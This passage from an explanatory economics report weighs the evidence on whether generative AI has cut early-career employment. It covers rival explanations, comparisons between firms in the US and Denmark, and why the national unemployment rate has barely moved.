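|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 |
| More openings that require AI skills | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Contraction in manufacturing | +2.22 | −1.60 |
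| Smaller foreign-born population | +0.14 | −0.11 |
| Changes in women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| All five together | −1.06 | +2.18 |
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 |

The five factors match the rise in graduates' unemployment well but predict only a third of the fall in the share employed. The model also estimates that shrinking factories raised graduates' employment by more than 2 percentage points, which is hard to believe as cause and effect. That estimate probably reflects other differences between states, and the estimate for AI may too.

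The study also does not measure whether AI does young people's work. Its AI variable is the demand for workers with AI skills, taken from job advertisements. Rodgers and Kassens believe that this demand raises the requirements for beginners. States with many such advertisements may also have had more technology companies, and so a deeper slump after the pandemic. The study does not clearly separate its two main factors either. If an employer stops advertising for junior analysts because AI does their work, the study counts this as a fall in general demand.

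Employers may also have stopped hiring because they don't know what AI will be able to do. The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* distinguishes this from AI taking over young workers' tasks, and adds that AI is only one of several sources of uncertainty. Employers who are uncertain might start hiring again once the outlook is clearer, but those who have given the work to AI probably won't. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using employment data. An experiment cited by Frank and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty about AI is holding back hiring. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

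A general shortage of openings explains why young people are struggling in so many kinds of work. It is less clear why a shortage would hurt them more in jobs that are more exposed to AI and, in the payroll data, most where people hand whole tasks to AI. Exposed jobs may always suffer more when hiring weakens, which can be checked against earlier slowdowns.

### The same gap in earlier recessions

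Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years just after them. Generative AI did not exist then, so any similar gap must have had another cause. They made the same comparison of young and older workers as for the recent period, using employer records from the same 21 states.

| Change in employment, log points | 2001 and after | 2008–2009 and after | 2022 to late 2025 |
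|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The three relative declines are almost the same size. Young workers in these industries have fallen behind by about this much twice before, so the size of the recent gap alone is not evidence that AI caused it. A gap between young and older workers in exposed jobs, which people often treat as characteristic of AI, has also appeared in ordinary recessions. But the margins of error are wide, and Meng and Chen did not test whether the three figures are equal.

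The totals are similar, but in both earlier periods exposed industries also lost workers aged 35 to 44. This time the number of workers in that age group seems to have grown slightly, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Employers who need less work done usually cut some experienced staff, so the recent pattern looks less like an ordinary slump.

There has also been no recession since 2022. Meng and Chen calculated the same measure for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, excluding the 2007–2009 recession. The relative change was usually between a fall of 8.4 points and a rise of 8.3, compared with the recent fall of 17.8. Young workers in exposed industries have therefore suffered a setback as large as in a recession. AI could be responsible, but so could a long hiring slowdown in which employers keep the staff they have. Neither earlier recession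 was like that, so comparing the recent fall with them can't rule it out.

### What each cause can and cannot account for

Several of these causes may have acted together. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for interest rates, degrees and remote work at once, the gap shrinks from 17.9 points to 8.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the data are consistent with no effect of AI and with one as large as the original estimate. Even a more precise estimate would not isolate AI's effect, because the controls for degrees and remote work may remove part of it, and the estimate may still include the effects of causes that nobody has measured.

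The separate estimates can't be added together because they cover different groups, periods and outcomes. Tucker's estimate of a quarter for monetary policy, Emanuel and colleagues' 64% for remote work and the St. Louis Fed's 45% for AI skills would total more than 100%.

| Cause | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| End of the pandemic boom | Most or all of the relative decline from mid-2020 to November 2022 | The further fall of about 17 points |
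| Tax rule on software research | Some of the slump in hiring developers | Losses in customer service, and growth among older developers |
| Interest rates | The drop in postings from spring 2022, and up to a quarter of the early-career decline | A gap that kept widening after rates fell |
| Weak market for graduates | Up to about half of the payroll gap, or more in the sample of firms present since 2021 | The gap in occupations where few workers have degrees |
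| Remote work | A shift towards experienced hires at firms that offered it | Most of the payroll gap, and losses in exposed jobs done on site |
| Outsourcing abroad | Fewer junior jobs that people can do from anywhere | Losses in exposed jobs done on site |
| General shortage of openings | Higher unemployment among young people with and without degrees | Why employment fell most where people hand tasks to AI |
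| Generative AI | The link with automating use, and a gap that has kept growing as AI improved | The decline before ChatGPT, and similar gaps after 2001 and 2008 |

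## Whether employers that adopt AI hire fewer people

Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to have more remote work and more workers with degrees, so it is hard to separate the effects of these factors by comparing occupations. Comparing employers could bring researchers closer to the cause. If two accounting firms in the same city recruit from the same universities and face the same interest rates, but only the one that has introduced AI stops hiring trainees, a weak market for graduates can't explain the difference.

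The main studies disagree about whether employers that adopt AI hire fewer people. In the United States, junior employment fell at firms that recruited people to introduce generative AI. In Denmark, early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, but not detectably more at workplaces that encourage AI use than at others. Most executives say that AI has not changed how many people they employ.

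### Why the comparison can mislead

Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in comparing employers that adopt AI with those that don't, but cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) on four problems. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption poorly, employers may change their hiring before they adopt, and one firm's adoption can affect jobs at another.

Firms that adopt AI often differed from other firms before they adopted it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists a study by Babina and colleagues in which American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster than others. A simple comparison could overstate AI's effect on hiring by including jobs that such firms would have created anyway. If early adopters were mostly technology companies that had over-hired during the pandemic, the comparison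 could also make AI look responsible for their job cuts.

Comparing employers that have adopted AI with those that haven't can miss jobs lost in anticipation of it. If two accounting firms expect AI to do trainees' work within two years, both may stop hiring trainees now, even if only one has bought the software. The comparison would then show no difference in hiring between them.

Competition between firms can also hide job losses. Suppose two accounting firms each have 50 trainees, and one uses AI to lower its fees and take clients from the other. The firm with AI keeps its 50 trainees, and its rival cuts to 40. The adopter looks better for trainees, though the two firms together employ 10 fewer. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem, because a comparison between firms can't measure a change that affects the whole market.

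Adoption is hard to measure because there is no agreed definition of it. The review lists an estimate that 11% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 have deeply integrated AI into their business processes. According to Brookings, a Washington research institution, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey finds that fewer than a fifth of American firms use AI in any capacity. Surveys of executives give much higher figures. In *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difference to the way the question is asked.

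Misclassifying firms usually makes an effect look smaller. If AI cuts the number of trainees by 10%, but half of the supposed non-adopters also use it, comparing them with adopters shows a fall of only about 5%. The choice of measure can also determine whether an effect appears. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) relates American employment growth from 2022 to 2025 to how much each industry used AI before 2022. Occupations that consist mainly of carrying out tasks grew more slowly in industries where a larger share of firms used AI. The association is close to zero when AI use is measured by the share of employees who work at firms that use it. The share of firms is probably the better measure because it predicts later AI use much more closely, but it may also reflect how much an industry uses digital technology in general.

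### American firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use job advertisements to identify firms that adopted generative AI. Their data are online CVs and about 199 million postings collected by Revelio. They searched the postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", which returned about 603,000. They then used a language model to select about 132,000 that sought a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. They count a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. In the May 2026 version of the paper, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms (3.7%) are adopters, and they account for 16% of the jobs.

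Revelio classifies jobs as junior or senior from the job title and the worker's career history and age. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing junior with senior staff inside each firm also gives a relative fall of about 9%, so a problem that affected all of a firm's staff equally can't explain it.

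The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, before most of these firms had first advertised for an integrator. About 30 firms a month posted their first such advertisement before 2023, compared with around 400 a month later. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. Executives did mention AI much more often in calls with investors from late 2022, but the data can't show why any firm stopped hiring.

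A second calculation measures time from each firm's first integrator advertisement. Junior employment shows no unusual trend in the two years before the advertisement, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that AI caused the fall than the general decline from 2023, because firms adopted AI at different times and a shock to the whole economy would have hit them all at once. The two results are easiest to reconcile if the early decline was mostly at the firms that adopted first.

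Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired about 4 fewer junior workers per quarter than the comparison with other firms would predict, while junior separations also fell by about 1. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as roughly 80%, but they measure it against an average of 5 junior hires per quarter, which matches the figure for all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 15 per quarter, so the drop is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

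Even that may be too high, because the calculation uses numbers of hires rather than percentages. If every firm cut junior hiring by a quarter, adopters would each make almost 4 fewer hires and other firms about 1 fewer. The method would then show a gap of nearly 3 hires, even though AI had no effect. The 9% fall in employment does not have this problem, since it is a proportional change.

Adopters also differed from other firms in ways that bear on the rival explanations. They had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for different trends among junior and senior staff in each industry. They also check how firms responded to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021, and find no sign that adopters cut junior jobs more than others. This is some evidence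 against the interest-rate explanation, but those years had no rate rises comparable to those of 2022 and 2023. Remote work is another possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that firms offering it moved away from beginners, and these firms may also be more likely to recruit AI specialists.

Junior jobs at adopters declined most in occupations where AI can do more of the work, as we would expect if AI were responsible. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, after subtracting the same difference at other firms. But these exposed junior jobs had grown unusually fast at adopters from 2018 to 2022, and the later fall reversed only about half of that growth. A correction after over-hiring would look similar. The main evidence against a correction is that exposed senior jobs had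 grown just as quickly and kept growing.

### Changing what a job contains

Employers can also respond to AI by changing the work people do. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched a sample of job postings to standard lists of tasks and found that tasks AI could do became rarer in adopters' junior postings after ChatGPT's release. They found no such change in senior postings. The result for junior jobs is only borderline statistically significant.

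Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, study such changes across the United States. They used a language model to score 9.4 million job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 on how much of the described work AI could speed up. The average score fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

The average can fall because employers advertise a different mix of jobs or because they change the tasks within similar jobs. A bank might advertise for fewer paralegals and more branch managers, or it might keep advertising for paralegals but ask them to meet clients instead of summarising contracts. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the decline and changes in tasks for 39.5%. The rest came from the two happening together. The mix of jobs accounted for 71% of the decline for senior jobs, while the decline for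 junior jobs was split more evenly between the two.

Wang and colleagues do not compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Postings for exposed jobs had been falling since the spring of 2022, so the change in the mix of jobs advertised may be due more to interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom than to AI. Those causes are less likely to explain why employers rewrote the duties of jobs they continued to advertise, though a new job description doesn't prove that the work has changed.

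An occupation could lose jobs at a firm whose total employment is stable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT. Demand for labour was later weaker in tasks with higher exposure. But according to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, more productive firms also expanded and hired people for other work, so total headcount changed little.

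### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours through December of that year. About 43% of workplaces explicitly encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 6% prohibited them.

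A difference-in-differences comparison shows no effect on earnings or recorded hours for chatbot users whose employers encouraged use. These users earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces without encouragement, even after allowing for occupation, age, sex and experience. A simple comparison of earnings is misleading because they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the difference-in-differences method removes that earlier gap.

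The confidence intervals around this null result rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 1% (FlowingData, 2025). Humlum and Vestergaard also find no effect on the earnings of people who used chatbots daily or who said they saved more than an hour a day. One reason may be that workers spent the time they saved on other tasks, as 85% of chatbot users said they did with at least some of it.

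Employers that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours by more than 2% relative to other employers, and they did not hire or lose noticeably more people. Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and marketing. This resembles the American pattern, but the fall was not detectably larger where employers encouraged AI.

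Humlum and Vestergaard calculate how much of the fall in early-career workers' share of employment AI adoption could explain. These workers made up about 8% of employment, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The estimates rule out an effect larger than about a third of a point at workplaces that encourage AI use. Since these are 43% of all workplaces, adoption could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, which is just under a quarter of the drop.

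The Danish figures are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the American one. If workplaces that encourage AI use had lost 9% of their early-career staff and nobody else, that group's share of their staff would have fallen from 8% to about 7.3%, which is twice the largest drop consistent with the estimates.

However, even where employers took no initiative at all, 41% of workers had used chatbots at work and 7% used them daily, compared with 76% and 18% where employers encouraged use but did nothing more. If daily use by everyone reduced a workplace's need for early-career staff by 20%, and less use had a proportionally smaller effect, this 11-point difference in daily use would lower the number of early-career staff by only about 2%. The study could not rule out an effect that small.

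Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-adopters were probably small too, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. But the survey covered only employed people, so it left out people who were never hired. The results also don't rule out hiring freezes by employers who expected AI to do more later. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes and wider economic conditions as possible reasons for the fall in early-career jobs.

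The most important Danish result for the American debate is that young workers can fall behind in exposed occupations without falling further behind at employers that promote AI. So the fact that young workers also fell behind in exposed occupations in ADP's payroll records isn't enough to show that AI replaced anyone. The Danish result doesn't rule out that AI replaced workers at American firms, especially after 2024.

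### Evidence from elsewhere in Europe

Other European studies find weaker hiring or employment of young people in exposed jobs, although some compare occupations rather than employers that have and haven't adopted AI. In Britain, research by Klein Teeselink finds effects in the same direction as the American evidence, and SIEPR describes similar negative effects on the hiring of exposed young workers.

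According to Meng and Chen, Palladino and colleagues studied permanent contracts in France and found that employers hired fewer young workers into highly exposed jobs but also ended fewer of their contracts. The number of young workers in these jobs may not have fallen, since fewer departures can offset fewer hires.

Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) compared occupations within the same Swedish employers. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of the results, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 5.5% in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release, while employment of those over 50 has risen slightly.

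Swedish law could also explain the age pattern, because it gives longer-serving workers more protection when employers cut jobs. If demand for accountants falls for any reason, the newest accountants are likely to lose their jobs first, and most of them are young. Meng and Chen note that Lodefalk and colleagues do not treat the age pattern alone as proof that AI replaced workers. Seniority rules can explain why the losses fall on young workers, but not why demand fell more in exposed occupations.

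A broader study of European firms, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), estimates that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% and does not reduce a firm's employment. The survey data run from 2019 to 2024, so the results also cover years before generative AI was in wide use. The study measures total employment, which could stay the same if a firm replaced beginners with experienced staff.

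### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

These answers are good evidence against large job losses across most firms, but they do not show that AI cost no jobs. If all firms were the same size and one in ten had cut its staff by 5%, total employment would be 0.5% lower. The loss would be greater if the firms making cuts were larger than average.

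Brookings advises caution about companies' own statements, because executives under pressure to show results from AI have an incentive to credit it with decisions they made for other reasons, including layoffs. That bias should make AI's reported effect too large, so the common answer that AI had no effect is more believable.

Executives expect somewhat more change ahead. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, who on average expected AI to reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Larger companies expected to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add technical staff. But if a 0.4% loss fell entirely on a group that makes up 4% of employees, that group would shrink by a tenth.

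### Why American and European results may differ

Strict employment protection does not explain the Danish result well. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, much as in the United States, so Danish employers could have cut staff. Such protection may matter more in France and Sweden, where it gives employers a reason to hire less instead of dismissing people.

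Slow adoption is not a convincing explanation for the Danish result either, because Danish workers had taken up generative AI at about the same rate as Americans. Bick and colleagues do find that Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do, largely because of differences in the workforce and in how firms are managed. The two main studies also cover almost the same period, so timing cannot explain why they disagree.

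| | Hosseini and Lichtinger, United States | Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as adoption | Advertising for someone to introduce generative AI | Encouraging staff to use chatbots |
| Share of adopters | 3.7% of firms | About 43% of workplaces |
| Adopters before ChatGPT | Much larger than other firms and more often in technology | Broadly similar to other workplaces in the same occupations |
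| Data end | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Junior or early-career employment | About 9% lower after six quarters | No detectable difference |

The studies most likely disagree because they define adoption differently and cover different employers. A firm that recruits AI specialists may be reorganising its work, while one that encourages staff to use chatbots may leave jobs much as they are, so both results could be right. But Humlum and Vestergaard also find no effect on employment where employers combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, so how deeply firms adopt AI may not fully explain the disagreement.

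The Danish comparison is a more convincing test of cause than the American one, because adopters in Denmark looked much like other employers. Firms' age, size and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations. The American adopters differed from other employers from the start, and those differences may explain some of the 9%. Neither study covers the period after coding agents came into general use. The gap in the American payroll records kept widening after both studies ended, and nobody has yet shown whether employers that adopted AI account for the increase.

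## Why the national unemployment rate has barely moved

The national unemployment rate is a poor guide to whether AI has cut openings for beginners. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Unemployment has risen a little since 2022, but by about as much in occupations exposed to AI as in others. SIEPR finds an increase of 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. We would expect these figures if AI had cost almost no jobs, but they are also compatible with substantial losses among young workers.

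### The affected group is small

People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the American labour force, according to Atkinson and Yamco's Dallas Fed article, *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. The payroll study's age group, 22 to 25, spans four years instead of five, so we assume it makes up 8% of employment. If 57% of this group work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, as in the payroll sample, then young workers in those occupations are about 4.6% of all workers (0.08 × 0.57). The table multiplies this share by different estimates of how far their employment has fallen.

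| Estimate | Size | Share of all employment | Rise in unemployment rate if all were looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, relative shortfall | 19% | 0.87% | 0.8 points |
| Payroll records, actual fall | 11% | 0.50% | 0.5 points |
| American Community Survey, slower growth to 2024 | 2% | 0.09% | 0.1 points |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of job losses from AI. It assumes that AI caused the whole decline, nobody else's employment changed, and every missing worker is unemployed. It also applies the payroll sample's 57% to the whole country, although that sample overrepresents exposed workers. The survey's 2% comes from comparing only the top and bottom fifths of occupations.

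If the survey is right, the group is too small to have moved the national rate much. About 150,000 extra unemployed people would not show up clearly in a household survey that can't reliably detect a monthly employment change below about 650,000. The missing workers in the payroll figures could raise the national rate by 0.5 or 0.8 points, which would be noticeable. If those figures hold for the whole country, many of these workers must have found other jobs or stayed out of the labour force.

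Atkinson and Yamco make a similar calculation with the CPS. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. This age group makes up 9% of the labour force, so a drop of 0.9 points is about 0.08% of the labour force. Even if all these people had become unemployed, they would have added only about 0.1 points to the national rate.

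The group of affected workers may grow. Fortune reported in June 2026 that young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year since then. Employment also fell by 1.7% over the past year among workers aged 31 to 34, though it grew by 2% among those aged 35 to 40. A similar decline among workers in their thirties and forties would affect far more people.

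### Other work has grown

Finance, information, and professional and business services employ about 34 million of the country's 159 million payroll workers. Their employment fell by 2% between April 2023 and the spring of 2026, while employment in all other sectors rose by 3.7%, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). Because the other sectors are much larger in total, they gained about 4.5 million jobs while these three lost about 700,000.

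White-collar sectors rarely lose jobs outside recessions. They added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023, and then lost 19,000 a month. But the whole economy added 114,000 jobs a month in early 2026. Hospitals, restaurants and schools employ far more people than technology companies and consultancies.

Heavy job losses in manufacturing in the 2000s also barely showed in the national unemployment rate. Between 2000 and 2006, American factories lost 3 million jobs, or 18% of their total, yet the unemployment rate in 2006 averaged only 4.6%. Many of the people who lost factory work retired early, stayed unemployed or took lower-paid jobs. As Massenkoff and McCrory point out in their Anthropic report, economists still dispute how many of those losses Chinese imports caused.

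Some of the growth since 2022 comes from building AI infrastructure. LinkedIn (2026) found that health care and the sectors that build this infrastructure were the only areas of growth in an otherwise slow market. Data centres need electricians and pipefitters, whose work has little exposure to AI. The number of these jobs is uncertain because official statistics group workers who build data centres with those who build offices and warehouses. Many of the jobs are temporary, since running a data centre takes far fewer workers than building one.

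Gains and losses can cancel out between employers too. In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

### Employers leave jobs unfilled

Atkinson and Yamco also looked at how young people enter and leave exposed occupations. The CPS interviews the same households more than once, so researchers can see whether someone had a job, was looking for one or was outside the labour force a month earlier. Young workers in the most exposed occupations were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Unemployed young people had become less likely to find work in these occupations, but the drop was not unusual compared with other groups.

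The clearest change was among people who had been outside the labour force, such as students. Since November 2023, the share of young entrants who found a job in a highly exposed occupation in their first month has dropped by more than 3 percentage points. Atkinson and Yamco say this is not typical of past business cycles, though they warn that something else related to exposure, such as education, could have caused it.

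The national unemployment rate reflects only part of the fall in hiring. Suppose 100 students start looking for work each month, and 12 of them find exposed jobs at once instead of 15. The other three add to unemployment only if they keep looking without finding other work. Some young people probably do end up unemployed, because entry into moderately exposed jobs also fell and entry into the least exposed jobs only held steady. Recent graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to New York Fed data that SIEPR cites.

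Comparisons of unemployment between occupations miss some of AI's effect on jobs because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the one they want. If a 23-year-old who would have been hired into an exposed occupation last worked in a café, the survey counts him as an unemployed café worker. This raises the unemployment rate in an occupation with little exposure to AI.

### Employers dismiss few people

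The number of unemployed people depends on how many people lose a job or start looking for one each month and how long they search. If 100 people in a town lose their jobs each month and take five months to find new ones, 500 are unemployed at any time. If job losses drop to 80 a month but the search lengthens to six months, the number falls to 480, even though people who lose their jobs take longer to find new ones.

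Layoffs in the United States are close to their historic low, and Axios reported in June that claims for unemployment benefits were low too. Goldman Sachs estimates that people who lose jobs exposed to AI take about a month longer than other displaced workers to find new ones.

This protection could disappear quickly. If dismissals in the invented town returned to 100 a month and the search still took six months, 600 people would be unemployed. Axios also warns that white-collar employment, which has fallen while the economy was growing strongly, could fall much further in a recession.

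### People take other jobs

Someone who cannot get a job in one occupation may take a job in another. In the payroll data, job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in less exposed occupations offset about two-thirds of their job losses in exposed ones. The data don't show whether the people in those extra jobs would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations.

This adjustment probably involves beginners more than established workers. LinkedIn found that moves between jobs were at a ten-year low, so experienced staff are unlikely to have moved out of exposed occupations in large numbers. A young person can start in a different occupation without changing jobs.

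A graduate who settles for another occupation does not count as unemployed, but may earn less or leave years of training unused.

### Studies that find no clear effect

Several studies have looked for AI's effect across the whole workforce and found little or none. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings examined how the share of workers in each occupation changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations would fall.

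The index of occupational change measures the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. Suppose a country has 50% of its workers in offices, 30% in care and 20% in construction, and the shares later become 46%, 33% and 21%. The changes of 4, 3 and 1 points add up to 8. Each worker who moves between groups is counted twice, so we divide by two to get an index of 4%.

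In a later review of the evidence, Brookings reports that the mix of occupations changed over three years at about the same pace as after the arrival of commercial computing in 1984 and commercial internet in 1996. The pace did not increase after ChatGPT's release. From 2019 to 2024, the mix changed faster than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when workers left farming in large numbers.

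This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval in the whole labour market, but much weaker evidence about young workers. Even the 11% fall in the payroll records, applied to the whole country as above, would raise the index by at most about half a point. If employers replaced beginners with experienced people in the same occupation, the index would not change at all. A pace of change similar to that of the computer era is also not entirely reassuring, since computers helped to eliminate most typing jobs.

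The researchers also found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed largely steady, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, and that unemployed people did not increasingly come from exposed jobs. This last finding is weaker because unemployed graduates often have no previous job in the occupation they trained for.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, compared unemployment among more and less exposed workers using five measures of exposure. Three, including the Felten measure they prefer, showed no detectable difference, according to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*. The other two showed unemployment 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points higher among exposed workers, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag did not treat that gap as evidence that AI was the cause. The SIEPR figures at the start of this section extend their analysis to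 2026 with the Felten measure and still show no larger rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have no observed exposure and found no systematic increase in unemployment since ChatGPT's release, but found tentative signs of slower hiring into exposed jobs at ages 22 to 25, TechInformed reported. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) repeated the unemployment comparison with CPS data. The gap between the two groups widened by 0.21 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.58. Even the top of that range would add only about 0.15 points to the national rate, because it applies to a quarter of workers.

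Unemployment is also a weak measure of losses that build up slowly. If an occupation loses one worker a month for 39 months and each finds another job after three months, the occupation has lost 39 workers, but only about three of them are unemployed at any time.

### What the null results leave open

A null result is an estimate that researchers cannot distinguish from zero. It may mean that AI has had no effect, or that the data are too noisy to detect one. Meng and Chen therefore ask how large a job loss would still be consistent with the employment data.

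They compare the data with an extreme case called full conversion, in which employers cut enough jobs to offset all the time that AI saves. The calculation has five steps.

1. Measure AI use. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI in surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026. They reported that it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours.
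2. Divide the time saved by the time spent using AI. For the survey dates that match the Budget Lab's comparison of employment in more and less exposed occupations, the answer is 0.36. An hour with AI saves about 22 minutes.
3. Suppose employers cut jobs by the same amount. In an occupation that spends 10% of its time using AI, employment would be about 3.6% lower.
4. Estimate AI time in each occupation by assuming that it rises in proportion to observed exposure.
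5. Find the largest response that would still produce an employment gap within the confidence interval. In Meng and Chen's version of the Budget Lab comparison, this is 0.39.

The log of an occupation's employment changes by −q times the share of its work time spent using AI, where q is the response. Under full conversion, q is 0.36. If one occupation spends 12% of its work time using AI and another spends 2%, employment in the first should then fall 3.6 log points more than in the second (0.36 × 10). With a response of 0.39, the difference would be 3.9 log points. The data would rule out full conversion only if the largest response compatible with them were below 0.36.

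| CPS comparison | Largest response compatible with the data | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Budget Lab, after removing the 2015–2019 trend | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of these comparisons is precise enough to rule out that employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, and the null results are also consistent with employers cutting nobody. The figure of 0.39 is the limit of what is possible, not the most likely response.

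Data from the OEWS employer survey lead to the same conclusion. Meng and Chen compared 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, controlling for pay and broad occupational group, and found that employment grew 0.7% more slowly for each additional standard deviation of observed exposure. The data are compatible with a loss of up to about 2.2%, so they can't rule out the 1.2 to 1.4% loss expected under full conversion. Ruling it out would require a standard error 51 to 64% smaller.

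Without the control for occupational group, the association grows to 2.7% and is clearly different from zero. But a similar calculation for 2016 to 2019 already shows 1.6% slower growth in these occupations, so much of the association may be unrelated to generative AI.

The comparison depends on strong assumptions: that every occupation responds to AI in the same way, that other employment trends are unrelated to exposure, and that the people who report their AI use resemble those in the employment data. Workers who move from exposed to unexposed occupations also distort the comparison.

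The fourth step is particularly doubtful. Across 22 broad occupational groups, Meng and Chen found that AI time rose only about a quarter as steeply with exposure as they assume, though the estimate is imprecise and may not hold for individual occupations. If exposed and unexposed occupations differ less in AI use than the calculation assumes, the null results would be consistent with an even larger response. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results, which is a reason not to put much weight on the narrow margin between 0.36 and 0.39.

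Employers are also unlikely to convert all the saved time into job cuts. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* puts the time saved at 3.8% among users and 1.4% across the workforce. About half of the users saved almost no time, a few saved more than 20%, and some took longer with AI. An employer can't easily turn 20 minutes saved by one accountant and an hour saved by another into one fewer accountant. But employers who expect AI to improve could cut more jobs than the saved time justifies.

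The national unemployment rate adds some information that comparisons between occupations lack. Cutting jobs equal to 2.2% of working hours would eliminate about 3.6 million of the country's 164 million jobs. If all those workers were now looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 2 percentage points higher than without AI. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with a rate of 4.0%. But the rate is consistent with much smaller losses, or with large losses in exposed jobs if most of the workers found jobs elsewhere.

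### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

Extending an old trend is another way to look for jobs that employers never created. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. RAISE US is a nonprofit that supports training for an AI economy and is backed by about two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

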